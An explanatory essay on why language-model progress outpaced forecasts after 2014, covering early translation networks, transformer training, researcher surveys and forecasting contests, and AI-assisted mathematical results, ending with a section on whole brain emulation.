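# Why language models advanced faster than researchers expected after 2014

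## What researchers expected in 2014, and how language models work

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In 2014 the systems most similar to today's models translated one sentence at a time, often badly. By late 2026 language models were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

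*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) tested a standard translation network of the time on a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network translated the first half correctly, then wrote in French that the right depended on "his state of health". *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a Google network that could write only the 80,000 French words in its vocabulary. It translated the name of Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member, as "Ulrich UNK", where UNK is the placeholder for an unknown word.

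On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs. The proof took months of expert guidance, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, but most of the 377 results that the rival company OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt each. In September, OpenAI had also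 announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

Most people who put forecasts of AI progress on record expected it to go more slowly than this. The question is why they were wrong. The candidate explanations are these:

- Capable AI did not require imitating the brain, so nobody had to wait for neuroscience.
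- More computation kept making the models better, where many researchers had expected the gains to fade.
- Companies spent far more on computation than earlier projects had.
- Training methods and data improved, so that the same computation produced a better model.
- Human text supplied a great deal of ready-made skill, which models could pick up by learning to predict it.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training favours what works, added a second push from about 2024.
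- The forecasts were careless or the tests flattered the models, in which case part of the surprise has little to do with the technology.

Several of these can be true at once. What matters is how much of the surprise each one accounts for.

### Expectations in 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a book about how machines might reach human ability and then far exceed it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), the notes of an online reading group from that autumn, lists Bostrom's five routes to superintelligence. One was artificial intelligence, meaning a program that people design. Another was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a copy of it on a computer. The others were improving human brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and building better networks and organisations of people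 and machines.

Bostrom considered several ways to build artificial intelligence. Researchers might rerun evolution inside a computer, though a rough calculation put this out of reach for a century. They might start with a modest program that improves its own design. Or they might draw on the brain, either following it closely or taking only a few key ideas. Language models are closest to this last approach, since artificial neural networks took only a few ideas from neurons. The notes do not mention training a network to predict enormous amounts of text.

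Bostrom thought artificial intelligence was the most plausible of the five routes, according to *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Bostrom's argument did not depend on copying the brain. He was cautious about timing, giving human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century".

The book drew on a survey of researchers that Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The years below are the median answers.

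| Group | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
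| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined median of 2040 is a little misleading. People from the conferences on general intelligence, who were professionally committed to the idea, gave 72 of the 170 answers and made the median earlier. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", including 28 people for the 90% level.

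The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire and called it "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they pressed 28 of the non-respondents for an answer, and three replied. Two of the three belonged to the group of most-cited authors, and both expected machine intelligence earlier than that group did. This is mildly reassuring, but two people are far too few to settle whether sceptics had stayed away.

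The typical respondent thought human-level machines were a generation or more away, but saw a one-in-ten chance of them within about a decade. The survey had no questions specifically about language. It shows the field's general expectations, but later surveys and forecasting contests are a better measure of how far off forecasts were, because their questions were narrower and covered the nearer future.

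It is more useful on the matter of the brain. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute the most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could tick as many as they liked from a list of seventeen. These were the ten most popular:

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science, the study of how minds work | 47.9% |
| Designs that join many mental functions in one system | 42.0% |
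| Methods taken from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems that act through a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Methods modelled on evolution | 29.0% |

Respondents gave weight to the study of minds and brains. Cognitive science ranked first, and neuroscience ranked above artificial neural networks, though only by about four people. In the general-intelligence group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did.

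But the next three rows are neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which are the main ingredients of a modern language model. Each got votes from more than a third of respondents, so the field had not overlooked them. The list had no option for combining them in one large network trained on text. The survey describes its options as "an eclectic mix", so the exact ranking doesn't matter much.

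Müller and Bostrom also looked for connections between the approaches respondents favoured and the dates they named, and found no important ones. This is evidence against the simple explanation that people's forecasts were too slow because they believed in brain imitation. If that were so, respondents who favoured brain-related approaches should have named later dates than those who favoured hardware and data. With 170 respondents, Müller and Bostrom could have missed a weak connection, but would probably have found a strong one.

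### Two inventions that few people took for a general method

The year 2014 is a good baseline because some of the crucial technology was already public. Modern language models descend from two methods published that September. A Google team showed that one neural network could read a sentence of any length and a second could write out its translation. They called this sequence-to-sequence learning. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on different parts of a text as it writes each word.

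Neither team presented its work as a way to reach general ability. Bahdanau and colleagues called their network "a promising step toward better machine translation" and toward a better understanding of natural language. Sutskever and colleagues went further, pointing out that answering a question also means turning one sequence of words into another. They expected their method to do well on many such problems, given enough training data.

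Researchers seldom claim more in technical papers than their experiments support, so this is weak evidence about what they privately hoped. Yoshua Bengio, who had just helped invent attention, a central part of the technology, spoke more broadly a few months later, in a passage that Brundage quotes. Bengio suggested that AI research might "one day face a kind of wall" as problems grew exponentially more complex, and that the same wall might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. He allowed that computers might one day be as smart as people, but he doubted that they would far surpass us, and he saw no clear path from more computing power to vastly more intelligence.

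### How a language model is made

The 2014 translation systems already worked much like language models. Sutskever and colleagues described the half of their system that wrote the French as essentially a language model that also takes the English sentence into account. Without the English sentence, that half is a network that continues text.

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits the sentence "The doctor admitted the patient." into "The", "doctor", "admitted", "the", "patient" and the full stop. Common words get a token each, and the program spells out rarer ones from several pieces, so a name like Hackenberg no longer has to be replaced with UNK. The vocabulary can then be quite small. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used about 37,000 tokens for English and German together.

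The network predicts each token from the ones before it. Given "The doctor admitted the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Patient" might get 0.25, "mistake" 0.10, and "banana" almost 0. To produce new text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

Training needs a number for how bad the predictions are, and this number is the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If "patient" had 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39. Had it been 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and with complete certainty it would be zero. The loss on a text of $T$ tokens is the average:

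$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which the Google translator had 384 million. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the network from the loss to calculate how much a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After one such step, "patient" might have a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.25. The larger model of Vaswani and colleagues was trained for 300,000 steps, each on a new batch of roughly 25,000 tokens in each language.

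None of this depends on the network's internal structure, which changed more than anything else between 2014 and 2017. The Google translator used long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM takes in one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates with each word. All the information the second network gets about the English sentence has to fit into the final summary, which in this case is 8,000 numbers.

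Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that such a summary was the bottleneck that made ordinary networks' translations go wrong after about 30 words. They instead kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the source sentence. Before writing each French word, the network calculates a weight for each English word and takes the weighted average of the English words' lists. These weights are called attention, and the network learns to set them by backpropagation, as it learns everything else.

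They trained networks with and without attention on the same data and compared their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the network that used it also translated the hospital sentence correctly. With longer training, the best attention network reached 28.5, still below the 33.3 scored by Moses, a conventional system that pieced translations together from stored phrases. It matched Moses only on sentences that contained no unknown words. The Google team scored higher without attention, reaching 34.8 by combining five LSTM networks and feeding in the English sentences backwards. Reversing the sentences alone added nearly five points, though the team had no complete explanation for why it worked.

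In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the running summary altogether and kept the attention. They called the result the transformer. In a transformer every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix the values. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for all the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the whole operation is

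$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where softmax is the function that produces the weights. In the example, the position just before "patient" can draw directly on "doctor" and "admitted", however many words stand in between.

Transformers can be trained faster than LSTMs because they process all the positions in a training text at the same time, while an LSTM cannot process the fifth word until it has finished the fourth. A transformer therefore makes all its predictions for the example sentence in one pass, with a mask that hides later tokens so that the network cannot copy the answer. This suits graphics chips (GPUs), which are built to do many calculations at once. However, the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

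On the same English-to-French test from 2014, the larger transformer scored 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The best earlier system in Vaswani and colleagues' comparison had scored 41.3 using about fifty times as much computation. Comparing 41.8 with the Google team's 34.8 would overstate the transformer's advantage, because it also ran on newer chips and learned from three times as many sentence pairs.

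Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training that transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released six years later in 2023, took roughly 900,000 times as much, an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023).

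The training data also changed. A translation network learns from pairs of sentences that people have translated, and the Google team used 12 million pairs. A network that only predicts text doesn't need translations, because its predictions can be checked against the next word on any page. Bahdanau and colleagues mentioned only in passing that one might "pretrain" part of their network on a much larger body of text in a single language. Pretraining has since become the first and broadest stage in making a language model. Henshall reports that two thirds of the text for LLaMA, a model Meta released in 2023, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with smaller shares from Wikipedia and the software site GitHub.

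A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good answers, and then, in more recent models, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. These later stages adjust the same parameters by backpropagation, but with far less text and a different standard for good output.

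## The forecasts and how far they missed

Many researchers have said that language models surprised them. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped invent attention, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that "I and many others have been surprised by the giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected a machine with anything like a human mind to take "hundreds of years", but by 2023 he spoke of his terror at "an oncoming tsunami". Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker in AI research, quotes both in *Language models surprised us* (2023), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Academics had told her much the same in private.

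These remarks came after the event, and people are bad at remembering what they used to expect. Dated, numerical forecasts recorded in advance are better evidence, and enough now exist to show a fairly clear pattern. Forecasters mostly expected advances in language, programming and mathematics to come later than they did, in one case by almost three decades. They tended to expect advances in robotics and games too early.

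### Exam questions, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from exams in 57 subjects, some at professional level. The best model at the time got 6.9% on MATH. Computer science students who tried a sample got between 40% and 90%, though they had only an hour for 20 problems and no calculators.

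Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to their accuracy. They assigned probabilities to the possible scores for June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected about 13% on MATH, and the best model reached 50%. On MMLU, they had expected 57%, and the best model reached 68%. They had thought scores this high were very unlikely on both benchmarks.

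Steinhardt had thought these forecasts were, if anything, too optimistic. He wrote in 2021 that even the top of his own range for MATH in 2025 might not have included 50%. The forecasters expected 52%, and models reached that level three years early. He suspects the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse, and recalls someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he had no written forecasts from other researchers to check this against.

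The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. The 50% came from Minerva, a Google model announced about a day before the deadline. Before that, the best published score was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a few days sooner, the forecast of 13% would have looked slightly too high. The MMLU result didn't depend on such close timing, because another model had reached that score in March.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit alone had put the MMLU result outside his range. He thought the MATH result would almost certainly have been a surprise even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that models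 would score above 50% on MATH by 2026.

The next year's forecasts were closer. In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group working out forecasts for June 2023, and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). MATH scores had risen by 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, and another year at that rate would take them to 85%. Because scores on a new benchmark usually rise more slowly after the first big jump, Steinhardt guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave 71%. The group also listed improvements that nobody had yet made to Minerva, estimated what each would add, and got about the same number. Steinhardt then raised his forecast slightly towards the one on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

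| Forecasters | Forecast made | For | MATH forecast | MATH result | MMLU forecast | MMLU result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August–September 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | July 2022 | June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2023 | 74% | 69.6% | Close to Steinhardt's | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 82% | 86.4% |

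Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time. When Steinhardt published his own forecasts, he had called their MMLU forecast too low because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have beaten it.

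Two good forecasts by one person are weak evidence, but they suggest that someone who knew how the models were improving could predict their progress a year ahead.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It surveyed them again in December 2024. The main question is when unaided machines will outperform people at every task. Müller and Bostrom had set a lower bar, most human jobs, so the two sets of dates are not comparable.

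*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, gives the median answer in 2016 as 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports medians of 2060 from the 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, and 2047 from the October 2023 survey, with 2,778. Nobody can yet tell whether these dates are right, but the timing of the change is odd. The median fell by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. It then fell by thirteen years in little more than a year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Part of the larger drop may come from the sample, because the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two.

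*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which researchers expected many milestones on narrower tasks sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

The narrower tasks are also easier to score. According to Cotra, researchers in the 2016 survey were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress in language and programming came sooner than they expected, and progress in games and robotics came later. They thought AI would write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

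The 2022 respondents did worse. In the middle of that year, they expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. Deciding when a model has met such a milestone takes some judgement, but not enough to explain the difference between months and years. These researchers also answered around the time of the Minerva result, so a striking forecasting miss on one test did not lead the field as a whole to expect much more progress.

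### The 2022 tournament

The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, pandemics or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic events. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and then revised their numbers. The institute has since published its scores for the first 38 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

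| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that models reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that models reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did not do terribly here, since things given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. A better model also raises all four scores together, so these were not four separate surprises. The superforecasters' numbers are harder to excuse. Steinhardt looked at their initial forecasts for MATH, made at about the time Minerva reached 50%, and found that they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Some of them may have submitted before they knew about Minerva, and they raised their forecasts later.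 One participant cited the result of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

Superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, which is evidence that they don't simply bet against all new technology. They expected 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts' forecast was 60 times too high. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts, so their trouble was with AI in particular. Both groups also greatly underestimated the cost of the largest future training runs.

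The institute also tried a simple rule that continued the current trend, and individual forecasters failed to beat it. Such a rule works well for things that change slowly or rarely happen, which many of the questions were about.

### Mathematics

The largest misses came later, in mathematics. In mid-2024, models still had trouble with high-school problems. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems written for top experts, according to the research group Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. The original FrontierMath benchmark has hundreds of unpublished problems that usually take a specialist hours or days.

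AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. The respondents were not generally sceptical about AI, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

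Other forecasts concerned the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one, and six were still open in 2025, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that puts monthly questions to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. LEAP (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and 277 experts answered.

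The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He also reports the median from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, whose results came out only in 2026.

| Who forecast | When | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Year in which AI solves an open problem of the Millennium kind | About 2054 | 2026 |
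| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | 60% | Happened in September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | Chance of the same by the end of 2027 | 7% | Happened in September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

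The researchers in the December 2024 survey, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences, thought AI was about thirty years from solving a problem of this kind. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later and the Riemann hypothesis two months after that. This is the largest miss recorded here.

LEAP's experts came closer, though they answered nine months later and faced an easier question, which counted substantial help from AI as enough. Their forecasts varied widely, with the most confident quarter giving at least 81% and the least confident quarter at most 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The panel's median of 60% by 2040 is hard to call wrong, because it is compatible with an early success. Todd's 7% had a much nearer date, and he calls it "woefully off". He was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath,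 but by 2026 models had already reached roughly the level he had expected for 2030.

The forecasts on Metaculus were also cautious. In November 2025, 230 people forecasting on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) put the chance at 38%. As late as June 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question is stricter, because the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. Alpöge's months of guidance would probably disqualify the Riemann proof. The 2035 forecast came from only 17 people, so it deserves little weight.

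In late August 2026, The Decoder's article *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* said the six problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans. One of them was solved within weeks. The article did quote one exception, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who thought more computing power might be enough.

There were many proofs, which makes a fluke less likely. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025.

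Mathematicians had not expected this either. When OpenAI released its hundreds of results in October, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens described one result, a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, as one "that I thought was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer, who found one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's proofs on quite different subjects, was "stunned". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier, even the most sceptical of his colleagues would have agreed to start worrying about runaway AI once AI solved Millennium problems: "Wake me up when that happens!" They chose that milestone because it seemed so remote.

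### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Steinhardt's contest had two benchmarks that were not about language. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly at classifying images subtly altered to fool them.

Metaculus had a mixed record too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than there was. Strong and consistent underestimation appears after 2021, mainly on questions about what language models can do.

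Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI agents take over more and more of AI research and superintelligence arrives during 2027. It has many dated numbers, so it is easier to score than most bold claims about AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

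The overall figure in February 2026 was about 0.65. Averaging the individual predictions without grouping them by topic gave 0.75. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, was one of the areas that moved more slowly than predicted. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model got 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark, forecasting 88% for the end of the year against a result of 81%. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

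Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall figure to about 0.75 in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 0.7 to 0.9. The forecasters were scoring their own work, but they published their figures, and most of the scores were unflattering. Sixteen months had passed since the scenario came out, so a pace of 0.7 to 0.9 means that events were about two to five months behind it. This error is small compared with those in the mathematics table. It is also not quite fair to call it overconfidence, because 2027 was the year the forecasters thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

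By November the comparison had changed again, with progress now ahead of the scenario on at least one measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive model. The figure covers one company and rests on rough estimates, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up, from all causes, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It can't replace the broader scores, but even these forecasters had predicted too little progress on this important measure.

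Other bold predictions have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI replacing radiologists by 2021
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
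- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so it isn't a fair sample of optimists, but it does show that anyone who believed the boldest claims would have been wrong many times. Todd advises allowing six to 18 months for what the leaders of AI companies expect within six.

### People who expected rapid progress

A few people predicted the direction correctly. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Cotra wrote in 2023 that many experts would "soon be surprised yet again", because forecasters were underestimating how much companies would spend on training. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for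 company hype.

So many people made predictions that some were bound to be right by chance, and it is easy to pick them out afterwards. Cotra and the *AI 2027* group are more persuasive than most because they explained their reasoning and kept making forecasts that could fail. Even they sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and one of Cotra's forecasts from that January looked too conservative by March.

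Everyone on the LEAP panel had seen years of forecasts like these fail before the panel made its own in April and May 2026. It estimated the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was an hour and a half. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians between 3 and 3.5 hours for experts, superforecasters and the public. According to Todd, models had already reached three hours in April.

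### What an explanation has to account for

Nearly all the forecasts that missed on language and mathematics predicted slower progress than occurred. If forecasters had only been guessing, about as many would have predicted faster progress than occurred. Something must have sped up progress or lowered expectations for years.

The explanation also has to be fairly specific to text, code and mathematics. Faster chips and more money might have helped robotics too, yet robotics advanced more slowly than researchers predicted in the 2016 survey. If computing power is the main answer, something else must have made it unusually useful for these subjects.

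The size of the errors also changed over time. MMLU scores in 2022 were about ten percentage points above the forecast, while the first Millennium problem was solved almost three decades earlier than forecast. An explanation that works for the models of 2022 may not be enough for those of 2026.

The repeated misses are the hardest part to explain. Steinhardt forecast the next year's scores quite well after seeing one bad miss and thinking about how models improve. If ignorance were the only problem, others should have caught up in the same way, and their later errors should have been smaller. Either most forecasters failed to learn from the earlier misses, or progress sped up again after they had adjusted.

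## Whether capable AI required imitating the brain

In 2014 the human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, and nobody knew how it produced thought. People could reasonably argue that progress would be slow, because if engineers had to learn the brain's methods first, AI couldn't arrive before neuroscience matured. But engineers built today's language models without any major new discovery about the brain.

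According to this explanation, nobody had to understand how the brain produces thought, and nobody had to copy its wiring or the rules by which its connections change as it learns. These are separate claims because someone could in principle copy a brain without understanding it, as one can photocopy a page in a language one can't read. The most ambitious plan for imitating the brain relied on this possibility.

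### What copying a brain would take

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), argued that emulating a brain requires a complete list of its parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part responds to signals. A computer could then reproduce the brain's behaviour even if nobody could explain why the cortex is organised as it is. Scientists would need some understanding of the brain, mainly to know what to measure and how to test the result. Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted this well-defined goal with ordinary AI, where nobody could measure the distance to success.

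Whole brain emulation has three stages. Scientists first preserve a brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them. The experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop thought the images would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimates how each one behaves. Finally, a computer runs the whole network, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

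The computing power needed to simulate a human brain depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knew. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for running the simulation at normal speed. The earlier year in the table is based on supercomputers continuing to improve at their past rate, and the later year is based on the slower rate of ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, for $1 million |
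|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of each group | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in small pieces of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| Metabolism | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

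The figure for electrophysiology, for example, comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ pieces, each needing 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps per second. Most of the workshop's experts favoured one of the three middle levels, whose figures differ by a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology was a detailed enough level. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) found a significant chance of it before 2064, provided that it is feasible at all.

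Brain mapping has since advanced a lot from a low base. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), scientists have fully mapped several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the neurons of mammals are harder to trace.

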